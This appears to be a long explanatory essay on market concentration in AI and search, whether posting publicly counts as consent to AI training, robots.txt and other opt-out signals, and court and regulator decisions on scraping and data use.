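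An AI developer's market share depends on how the market is defined. In an invented example, Alpha runs a popular chatbot, while Beta runs a search engine with AI answers and a less popular chatbot. People ask chatbots 4 billion questions a day, 2.4 billion of them to Alpha's and 1 billion to Beta's, so Alpha has 60% of the chatbot market and Beta has 25%. People also make 10 billion searches a day, 9 billion of them with Beta. If chatbots and search engines are counted as one market, Alpha's share is about 17% and Beta's is about 71%. If the market is instead the $100 billion a year that businesses spend on models, Alpha has 30% and Beta has 10%.

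| Market | Alpha's share | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 60% | 25% |
| Models sold to businesses | 30% | 10% |
| Search with AI answers, including chatbots | 17% | 71% |

Alpha might be a monopolist if chatbots are a market of their own, and Beta might be one if chatbots compete with search.

Courts have only rough market-share thresholds for monopoly. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. EU law usually presumes that a firm with 50% of a market is dominant.

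### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia designs the chips that most developers train on. It supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and has about 90% of the AI chip market, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026). The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Those chips add to the world's computing power, but until recently few outsiders could buy them.

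Huxiu puts Nvidia's profit margin at 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. A 75% margin on a $30,000 chip leaves $22,500 for research, overheads and profit. A firm usually can't keep such a margin for long if its customers have a good alternative.

Google's chips may come to rival Nvidia's. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI plans to buy some, and Anthropic has tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to them. But Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training models to running them.

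Nvidia's power is a poor reason for disregarding AI developers' interests, because developers are the customers who pay its prices.

Developers also need data centres, which many of them rent from cloud companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that Amazon had 26% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. No other company had more than 4%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares, so a single firm with the whole market scores 10,000. Cloud computing scores about 1,350, below the 1,800 mark above which the 2023 US merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated.

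That score makes the cloud market look more competitive than it is for customers who want to switch providers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK cloud spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched providers in a year.

Computing power for AI is also more concentrated than cloud spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the computing power in operation. They therefore rely partly on companies that sell competing models.

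### Models sold to businesses

Businesses pay for API access to models so that their own software can use them. Anthropic gets 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). These shares give a concentration index of about 4,070, more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its estimate deserves some caution.

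Other ways of counting make Anthropic look less dominant. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses spending records from business customers of Ramp, a payments company. In October 2026, 44.8% of these customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports an August survey in which 162 firms named their main platform for AI agents. OpenAI was the main platform for 33% of them, Google for 24% and Anthropic for 11%.

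Only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI, so at least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% paid both leading suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI. That is about half of the customers who bought AI. A business that already uses two suppliers can shift work from one to the other fairly easily.

Market shares also change quickly. Menlo estimates that a year earlier, Anthropic had 40% of API spending and Google had 21%. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, went from 4.1% to 6.3% of Ramp's customers in one month.

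The average price these customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month. Competition may not explain the fall, because some customers may have moved to cheaper models, and even a monopolist cuts its prices when its costs fall. Suppliers' treatment of large customers is better evidence. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic has been strict about discounts, and OpenAI has responded with more flexible terms. Anthropic seems to have some power over its prices, but competition from OpenAI limits that power.

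### How far behind the alternatives are

Several firms have had the best public model at different times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Customers who don't want to pay the leader can instead use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the same index since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts recent lags at roughly 2 to 3.5 months.

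How far open models lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, but only 4–6 months on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, even by accident, so the longer gap could be closer to what customers would notice. A single release also makes a large difference. The same paper found the smallest gap around January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the widest gap, nearly ten months, with DeepSeek's V3 a month earlier.

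If open-weight models lag only a little behind the best models, that limits what the leading developers can charge. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer if the best model does it, and $90 if an open-weight model does it at a cost of $20. The open-weight model leaves the customer $70 better off, so the leader can't charge more than $30. In Menlo's figures, open-weight models account for 19% of use but only 4% of spending. If both figures cover the same customers, a unit of use costs less than a fifth as much with an open-weight model as with a closed one. Many businesses still pay for closed models, which suggests that they value the difference.

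New competitors face very high costs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a firm that caught up would need 25 times as much two years later to keep up. One data centre that Anthropic uses, in New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion. These costs haven't kept everyone out. Epoch AI found that sites belonging to SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Meta and others had each held the record for the largest AI data centre, though each of these companies is huge or is backed by one that is.

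The leading developers' advantage is also larger than a comparison of public models shows. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they sell. An unreleased model doesn't add to a developer's market share, but the developer can use it to build its next model.

### Assistants and search

ChatGPT has at least one very large rival, Google's Gemini. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In October Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Market shares can't be calculated from these figures because one counts weekly users and the other monthly users. Users can switch by opening another app, though they may leave behind years of saved conversations.

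Google's position in search is much stronger. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in text adverts on search pages. Google handled about 90% of US searches and about 95% of those on phones. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion to Apple, phone makers and others, mainly to make its search engine the default. Mehta held that these deals kept rivals from getting the users they needed to improve their search engines.

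Google's success came only partly from these payments. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) writes that Google first won the market with a better product, but criticises the courts for treating its later conduct too leniently. Vaheesan works for an institute that supported the government in court.

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals for distributing Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay for default placement. Mehta gave the rise of generative AI as a reason for restraint, saying that AI companies were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been for decades.

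Both sides have appealed, and Mehta's finding stands until the appeals court rules. The enforcers want to keep the finding of monopoly but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google could otherwise use the "fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" to buy future default placements, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replies that "competition on the merits" is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

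### Data that only one company has

Google's share of search also gives it data that nobody else can scrape. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. It can see which results people click on and use this to improve its rankings, which attracts more users.

Chatbot developers may gain a similar advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead of open-weight models by training directly on feedback from users. Any developer can get the radio hobbyist's answer from Common Crawl, but only the company whose chatbot passed it on can see the user's reply that the amplifier still hums. Companies rarely sell this kind of data, so calculating market shares for it makes little sense, and it matters mainly as a barrier to competitors.

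### What competition authorities have said

Authorities have worried most about companies that use power in an older market to gain an advantage in AI. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and limit other firms' access to computing power and skilled workers. They didn't conclude that the partnerships were illegal.

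In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control of it. In October the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for firms with substantial and entrenched market power. The decision covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

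In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google unfairly uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI, and another into Meta's policy of keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that the policy appeared to break competition rules, given Meta's likely dominance in messaging.

None of these decisions found that a company had a monopoly in AI models.

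### Which word fits

| Layer | Best description | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Market power, close to monopoly | Nvidia's share and margin are very high, but Google's chips are gaining |
| Cloud computing | Market power | Three firms lead, and customers rarely switch |
| Leading models | Some market power | The best models earn a premium, but leads are short and many customers use two suppliers |
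| Smaller and open-weight developers | Neither | Customers have many substitutes |
| Consumer assistants | Probably some market power | Two services are enormous, and habit may keep users from switching |
| Search | Monopoly | Google has about 90% of US searches, and a court found that it kept rivals out illegally |
| Private user data | Neither by itself | It strengthens a firm's position in other markets |

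The monopoly argument therefore has a sound factual basis for Google in search, though even there the appeal could change the legal finding. It best fits a rule about AI answers on Google's results pages. In the market for models sold to businesses, Google is a distant third by Menlo's count. The argument currently gives no reason to ignore Anthropic's or OpenAI's losses, though that could change if one developer's lead grew from months to years.

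## Whether posting in public is consent, and whether people can refuse

Google's monopoly in search also affects website owners, because many of them rely on it too much to block its crawler. That matters if developers need consent to train on public pages. Some people think developers already have that consent, because anyone who posts on the open web has agreed to let others use the post.

### What consent requires

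Consent can make it acceptable to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. For example, a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent usually commits an assault.

To consent, a person has to know roughly what they are agreeing to, so a patient who signs a form in a language they can't read hasn't agreed to the operation. They also need a real option to refuse. Employees who sign something under threat of being sacked haven't given valid consent. Consent also covers a particular purpose, so someone who gives blood for a cholesterol test hasn't agreed to let the laboratory sell their genetic profile. EU data protection law similarly requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous.

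Many things don't require consent. For example, a critic can review a novel against the novelist's wishes. If the radio hobbyist never consented to training, that wouldn't show the training was wrong, but it would remove one common defence of it.

### Publishing without a block

Rich Skrenta, who runs the Common Crawl Foundation, offered that defence in early 2024. Marketplace's *The economy and ethics of AI training data* reports that Skrenta thinks people who publish something online without telling crawlers to avoid it are consenting to its use by AI. He argued that they posted it for people to see, and that "robots are people too".

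Silence sometimes amounts to consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells a board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have all agreed. Simmons thinks this works only because they know that their silence will count as agreement, know how long they have to object, can object easily and won't suffer much if they do.

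An American court reasoned similarly about web pages in *Field v. Google* in 2006. Blake Field had put 51 stories on a website and sued Google for giving users access to stored copies. He knew that Google would copy the pages and that a short piece of code would stop it from offering the copies, but he deliberately left the code out. The court held that this gave Google an implied licence.

Skrenta's claim is plausible for a newspaper with a legal department that leaves AI crawlers unblocked in 2026, because the newspaper is in much the same position as Field. It is much less plausible for the hobbyist. Anyone who answered questions on a forum before ChatGPT came out had little reason to think that silence meant agreeing to AI training, and no easy way to object, because the forum's owner controls its robots.txt file. Some objections also became possible too late. OpenAI did not publish the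 name of its training crawler, which a site needs to block it, until August 2023, several months after it released GPT-4.

Skrenta could reply that people know about AI training by now. Many site owners do, since Marketplace reports that the number of sites blocking Common Crawl doubled after ChatGPT's release. But a hobbyist who knows about training and uses someone else's forum may be able to refuse only by no longer posting. How big a sacrifice that is depends on whether there is another good forum that blocks crawlers, or whether everybody who understands old radios is on this one.

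### The setting in which people share things

Someone who chose to make a post public may have agreed only to certain uses of it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in her privacy theory of contextual integrity, most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Nissenbaum argues that people share information in particular settings, each with its own expectations about where the information may go next. She therefore rejects the division between private information, which deserves protection, and public information, which anyone may use.

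The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. The same reasoning applies in public places. People walking down a street expect passers-by to see them, but they don't expect someone to record every face and sell a list of who was there.

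On the repair forum, the hobbyist gives advice to people with broken radios, who can read it for free, see the hobbyist's username and reply with thanks or corrections. When a developer trains a model on the advice, it goes to a new recipient, usually loses the username and helps to make a product that people pay for. Ed Newton-Rex, who founded a non-profit that certifies models trained only on licensed or approved data, makes a similar point about creators. Newton-Rex told Marketplace that creators have always accepted that people will learn from their work, but that large-scale training by companies was never "part of the social contract".

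Goetze also appealed to the terms on which artists share their work. Search engines were a problem for that argument because they broke with established practice without seeming to wrong anyone. Nissenbaum's theory can account for them, because under it a use that breaks with expectations is justified if it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old practice did. Search engines met this condition by helping people find the pages that authors had published for them to read.

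Nissenbaum's theory may even favour training on the hobbyist's post. A repair forum exists to help strangers fix things, and a chatbot that explains capacitors does that too. The case against training would be much stronger for a forum where bereaved parents talk, because they write for people who share their situation, and a paid chatbot does little for that purpose. The case would also be stronger for the repair forum if chatbots drew away the people who answer questions there. The theory therefore doesn't give one answer for the whole web. She designed it for personal information, so it fits a novel less well than a forum post.

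Loakman and Lin's survey asked whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Among respondents, 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners opposed this, so they don't think that making something public is enough to allow training on it. Loakman and Lin discuss the answers as views about copyrighted work, but the question was broader. The survey didn't ask about opt-outs, and someone could object to training without explicit consent but still accept an opt-out that worked well.

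The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, Reddit, industry contacts and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in one another's surveys, and encouraged participants to pass the survey on. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer. Most respondents were European and over half were millennials. Among the public, 30% worked in technology outside AI, though their answers didn't differ significantly from other people's. A representative sample would probably give different percentages, but it would have to differ greatly from this one to turn the 4% of the public who were in favour into a majority.

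### How a site refuses a crawler

A site's owner can use robots.txt to list crawlers by name, along with the parts of the site that each one should avoid. This file turns away OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and leaves the site open to all other crawlers:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow:
```

The slash stands for the whole site, and the star stands for every crawler not already named. The blank after the last colon means nothing is off limits.

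A site's robots.txt file states which pages crawlers may visit, but it can't enforce those rules. A crawler downloads the file first and follows it only if its operator has programmed it to. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, a paper by researchers at Sony AI, notes that the convention dates from 1994 and began as a guideline, not a binding contract. An owner can also set the site's server to reject a crawler's requests, though a crawler that gives a false name may still get in.

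Robots.txt has more legal force in Europe. Since 2019, EU copyright law has let people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the owner must reserve it in a machine-readable form. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes robots.txt as legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

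The main weakness of robots.txt is that it lets site owners block particular crawlers but not particular uses. Academics who study hate speech use Common Crawl's archive, and so do companies that build chatbots. An owner who wants to help the academics but not the companies can't do so with robots.txt, because blocking Common Crawl's crawler keeps the page from both. Several newer signals are meant to fix this.

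| Signal | Where the owner puts it | What the owner can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One file for the whole site | Visits by particular crawlers |
| Robots meta tags | The code of each page | Indexing, archiving or display in search results |
| Content signals, proposed by the web company Cloudflare | An addition to robots.txt | Training or use in AI output |
| AI Preferences, a draft internet standard | An addition to robots.txt | Training, use in AI output or search |
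| TDMRep | A file on the site, the code of a page or the work's own metadata | Whatever uses the owner specifies |

These signals also work only if developers obey them. The hobbyist can't set most of them, because only someone who runs the site can. TDMRep is a partial exception, because an illustrator can put a refusal in a picture's metadata, where it stays with the copies unless someone removes it.

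The Sony researchers doubt that refusing at the training stage can work well. Copies of a popular work are all over the web, and its owner can't attach a refusal to each one or keep up with every new developer. They would like rights holders to control how people use their works through a finished model. Works would be off limits by default, and a software agent would check each request against the owners' conditions. A songwriter might allow a parody for a school play but not for an advert.

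The proposal would tie consent to a specific purpose, which a simple yes or no to training can't do. It seems most practical when a user names a song or an artist in a request. But when a user asks why an amplifier hums, without naming anyone, it is very hard to work out which forum posts shaped the answer. The proposal would therefore do more for owners of well-known works, such as Sony, than for hobbyists who post on forums.

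### How many sites refuse, and how well it works

Refusals increased sharply after ChatGPT came out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three popular text datasets. In one of them, C4, new robots.txt restrictions between 2023 and 2024 put about 5% of the text fully off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was over 28%. The sites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the text. The gap suggests that many sites whose terms forbid crawling still allow it in robots.txt, so a developer that obeys only robots.txt will often break a site's terms.

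Lee and colleagues looked for similar restrictions on images in CommonPool, a public list of 12.8 billion links to captioned images that its curators compiled from Common Crawl. They took a sample of the entries with English captions and read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images. Of the images from those domains, about 60% came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. Only 3% came from domains whose terms also mention AI, so most of the prohibitions are general.

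The 50 domains supplied about 45% of the English sample, so scraping bans covered at least 27% of it (0.60 × 0.45). The share may be much higher, because the researchers didn't read the terms of the smaller domains. But the terms they read often belonged to companies that store images for other sites. Amazon's terms for its storage service, for example, are weak evidence of what a photographer who uses it wants. The 60% therefore better measures how many images developers may have scraped against a host's rules than how many creators object.

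The robots.txt files show more clearly that owners object to AI in particular. Of the images from sites whose files named the crawler GPTBot, 93% came from sites that shut it out entirely. No file that named Google's image-search crawler shut it out entirely. The 93% overstates how common refusals are, since owners who are happy to admit GPTBot have little reason to name it. Of all the images with robots.txt data, about 48% came from sites that shut GPTBot out entirely.

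Many of these refusals don't stop anyone from using CommonPool. The dataset contains links to images, not the images themselves, so everyone who trains on it has to download them from the original sites. The usual software for doing this doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler, so a rule against GPTBot doesn't apply to it. The researchers also found many files that disallow Common Crawl's own crawler. They suspect the owners added these rules after Common Crawl had saved their pages. If so, the links stayed in the dataset, and scrapers kept following them to sites that had since refused.

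Some crawlers also ignore refusals addressed to them. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work the Sony researchers cite, found that crawlers complied less often as the rules became stricter, and that many rarely checked robots.txt. Some malicious crawlers posed as ones the site allowed.

Even a refusal that every crawler obeys does not affect existing models. Luca Soldaini, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Marketplace that retraining current models without the material people want removed would be very costly and slow.

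### When one crawler serves both search and AI

A site that refuses GPTBot loses little search traffic, because Google doesn't use GPTBot to rank pages. Refusing Google is much harder. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), published in January, explains that Google's main crawler collects pages both for ordinary search listings and for generative AI, including the answers above the listings, the Gemini assistant and the development of the models behind them. Site owners had three main ways to limit these AI uses.

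- With "noindex", a page disappears from Google's listings as well as from its AI answers.
- With "nosnippet", Google still lists the page but shows no extract from it, either in the listing or in AI answers.
- With "Google-Extended", Google doesn't use the page to train future Gemini models or to inform the Gemini assistant's answers. Google says this doesn't affect a page's ranking, but it didn't cover the AI answers in search.

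A group of news and press publishers whose data the CMA analysed got 37% of their online referrals from Google. Google's research found that showing less detail in listings, roughly as nosnippet does, cut traffic to publishers by 45%. At these rates, a site with 1,000 referrals a day would lose 370 by using noindex and about 167 by using nosnippet. Google published its research in 2019 as part of a campaign against a European copyright law, so it had a reason to emphasise how much publishers gain from extracts. But the CMA reached the same broad conclusion, that publishers had "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their pages.

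Google's market power is a reason to doubt that a newspaper truly consents when it lets Google's crawler in. The newspaper may know exactly what Google does with its articles and still have no real option to refuse. This doubt doesn't require giving Google's interests less weight than usual, because it rests on what the newspaper would lose by refusing. It would largely disappear if Google let publishers refuse AI uses without losing their place in search.

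On 3 June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers and from training, including later fine-tuning, without ranking them lower for it (*Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026). Google must also explain how it uses their pages in AI and tell them how often people see and click on their material in AI answers. "Publisher" means anyone who makes content available on the web, so the order covers a forum where a hobbyist posts, but it gives the choice to the forum's owner, not the hobbyist. Most of the order was due to take effect in early December 2026. Google has until March 2027 to let publishers refuse page by page.

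The order doesn't require Google to remove anything from models it has already trained, and Google may still obtain refused pages from open datasets. Many publishers asked for separate controls over training and AI answers. Google objected that a publisher could then keep the traffic from AI answers while withholding the training data that makes such answers possible. The CMA didn't require separate controls, mainly because it thought they would make the choice too complicated. This makes consent less specific, since a publisher that wants links in AI answers but objects to training may have to accept both or refuse both.

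Many publishers also wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one and allow the other. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the new controls but cost much more, because a second crawler would have to visit the whole web again. Google's main crawler already accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025.

On the same day as the UK order, Google announced a worldwide opt-out from its AI search features. The European Commission had been investigating Google's use of publishers' pages since December 2025, and in July it asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that a publisher that opts out may lose visibility in the part of the results page that people look at first.

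Competition between publishers makes this worse. Suppose ten newspapers report the same election result, and Google's AI answer draws on all of them. If one opts out, Google can still write nearly the same answer from the other nine. The newspaper that left loses its link in the answer, and readers have no more reason than before to click on it. All ten might do better if they opted out together, but none gains by going first. So even when opting out carries no ranking penalty, publishers can still have little bargaining power. The CMA has said it will consider further measures to secure fair terms for publishers if needed.

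The Commission was still investigating Google at the end of October 2026, when five French publishing groups submitted a complaint to it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that they object to the lack of transparency and effective control over Google's use of their articles. Their public statement contains no traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge how much traffic they have lost to the AI answers since these launched in France in July. If the Commission finds against Google, it can fine the company up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

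### Whether people can freely consent to a dominant company

In July 2023, the EU's highest court considered how market power affects consent in a case about Meta. Germany's competition authority had forbidden the company to combine Facebook users' data with data about their activity on other sites and apps without their consent. Meta challenged the decision, and a German court asked the EU court how to interpret the law.

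The EU court held that people can give valid consent to a company even if it dominates its market. But dominance is an important factor in deciding whether users consented freely, because they may have no good alternative and the company may be able to impose terms that aren't necessary for the service. The company has to prove that the consent was free. Users must be able to refuse unnecessary uses of their data one by one without giving up the whole service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without those uses.

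Suppose Instagram told an illustrator to agree to AI training or close their account. Under the ruling's reasoning, clicking "agree" would probably not be free consent, because the illustrator would otherwise lose an audience they couldn't find elsewhere, and Instagram can show pictures without training on them. If Instagram let the illustrator refuse only the training, agreeing could be valid consent. The ruling concerns personal data, not copyright, but its reasoning about choice seems to apply equally well to creative work.

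Some small organisations are also hard to leave. The only online forum for people with a rare disease may be tiny, but its members have no similar forum to move to. If the owner makes them accept AI training as a condition of staying, their consent is doubtful.

### Weighing a developer's interests against people's rights

EU law sometimes allows a developer to use personal data without consent. One legal basis for this is "legitimate interests", which involves three steps.

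1. The organisation must have a lawful and genuine interest in using the data. A commercial interest can qualify.
2. It must need the data for that purpose, which means that nothing less intrusive would work about as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the organisation's interest.

The last step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, gave advice on AI models in December 2024. It said regulators should consider the setting in which an organisation collected the data and whether people know their data is online. This is close to Nissenbaum's view, since a post being public is relevant but doesn't settle the question.

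Meta relied on legitimate interests to train AI on the public posts of adults who use Facebook and Instagram in Europe. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator, then announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. Users could fill in a form to object. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training before it began.

The court refused in May 2025. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building its models and that no less intrusive method would work as well, because training needs a great deal of data that nobody can reliably anonymise. It then found that Meta's interest outweighed the users' rights, even though the posts would include some sensitive information and some data about children and other third parties. Meta planned to use only posts that search engines could also find, and to leave out direct identifiers such as names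 and email addresses. Users could also keep their posts out by objecting or by making them private.

The court examined the case only briefly because the proceedings were urgent. Its reasoning is least convincing for people who don't use Meta's services. If a friend posts a public photograph of someone who has no account, that person can't make the post private and may never learn that it exists. A user who hasn't logged in for years may also miss the notice about training. The objection form, like robots.txt, helps only people who know about it.

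The EU court had applied the same test to Meta's personalised advertising in 2023. It ruled that users couldn't reasonably expect Meta to use their data for this without their consent, even though the service was free, and that their rights outweighed Meta's interest in paying for the service through such adverts. Meta was just as commercial and no less powerful in the training case, but the Cologne court ruled in its favour. European law therefore doesn't automatically disregard a dominant company's interests, since both courts weighed Meta's interests against its users' rights.

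## Who owns what users post

Neither of those courts had to decide who owned the data Meta wanted to use, because data protection law covers information about people regardless of who owns it. Ownership matters more in American scraping disputes, where several platforms have tried to control posts that belong to their users.

### Who could object to one comment

Suppose the radio hobbyist writes on the forum that the main capacitor in a certain amplifier usually fails after about 30 years. The hobbyist adds that they discovered this while repairing the amplifier for a neighbour, whom they name and describe as housebound since a stroke.

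The hobbyist holds the copyright in the wording and can object to unlicensed copying, though fair use may defeat the objection. A three-word reply would probably be too short for copyright.

A site usually has only a licence to what its users post. Under X's terms, for example, users keep ownership of their posts ("What's yours is yours") and give X a non-exclusive licence to copy, adapt and distribute them, and to let others do the same. The licence protects X if a user sues it for copying, but gives X no right to stop anyone else from copying the posts.

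The neighbour did not write the post and owns no part of it, but may have the strongest reason to object, because strangers can now read about the neighbour's health. Nobody owns a fact, so nobody can object as an owner when a model learns that the capacitor fails after 30 years.

The hobbyist might be happy for developers to use the post, but that wouldn't resolve the complaint of a neighbour who is horrified. The forum has the weakest claim to the words, but it owns the servers, writes the terms of service and can afford lawyers, so platforms like it have fought most of the best-known cases.

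### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ, a small analytics company, used bots to copy public LinkedIn profiles and sold the results to employers. One product predicted which employees were most likely to leave for another job. LinkedIn's staff had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015, and one of them won an award there. In May 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, and warned that further scraping would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. LinkedIn was also planning a similar product of its own. hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept public profiles open to it while the case went on.

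The appeals court upheld the order. The hacking law forbids using a computer "without authorization". Berzon (2022), in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, reasoned that this phrase probably refers to pages behind a password or similar gate, which a public profile doesn't have.

LinkedIn also argued that it was protecting its members' privacy. About 20% of active members who updated their profiles in one year had used a setting that stops LinkedIn from telling their contacts about the change. Some of them may have been hiding a job search from their boss, and hiQ offered to predict who was looking for a new job. But the court thought LinkedIn's own conduct undermined the privacy argument, because LinkedIn sells a product that helps recruiters use the same public profiles to approach people, as the law firm Goodwin (2022) explains.

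hiQ eventually lost. In November 2022 the trial judge held that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and a month later it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. The case is therefore good evidence that scraping public pages isn't hacking, but not that platforms can't enforce their terms.

LinkedIn's position is stronger when a scraper gets past its login. It accused two other companies of creating millions of fake accounts to collect members' data. Smalley (2026), in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*, reports that the companies agreed to stop and to delete the data they had taken.

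### X v. Bright Data

In July 2023, X sued Bright Data, which sells scraped public data and scraping tools. X alleged that Bright Data had used X's servers without permission and had copied and sold users' posts.

In May 2024, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed both of X's complaints in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. He later ruled on the authors' suit against Anthropic. X hadn't described any real damage to its servers. Its complaint about copying relied on state law, and Alsup held that federal copyright law preempted, or overrode, that complaint.

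- Users keep the right to decide who copies their posts. A photographer may want everyone to share a picture, but X's terms would let X forbid it.
- Copyright law lets people make fair use of a post for nothing. X would make them ask, and pay, for the same thing.
- Nobody owns usernames, likes or very short comments. X would gain control of these too.

X could have tried to avoid the problem by making users sign over their copyright. Alsup explained that this would endanger the legal protection platforms have when they merely host what other people write. For example, X generally isn't liable if a user libels someone. In his view, X wanted to keep this protection and also charge for the posts as if it owned them.

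X then alleged that scrapers made up only 3–5% of its traffic but 99% of the requests to some parts of the site, and that they forced it to maintain 10–20% more server capacity, costing over $100 million a year. In a second *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* order (2024), Alsup let X pursue its claims about server load. He still rejected the ones about copying, as McCarthy (2025) explains in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*.

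The distinction seems right. A platform that pays for extra servers has lost its own money and could reasonably ask scrapers to slow down or share the cost, but that doesn't give it a say over what they do with the hobbyist's words.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping posts to train Claude, alleging around 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots. Its five claims under California law included breach of contract, interference with its servers and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court and argued that the claims were really about copying what users had written, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). If so, copyright law would preempt them, and Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts.

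Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to the state court. She accepted that copyright covers the kind of material on Reddit, but found that every claim involved something besides copying (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). Reddit alleged that Anthropic had broken the site's rules about how and why bots may use it, burdened its servers, interfered with its privacy promises to users and misled Reddit.

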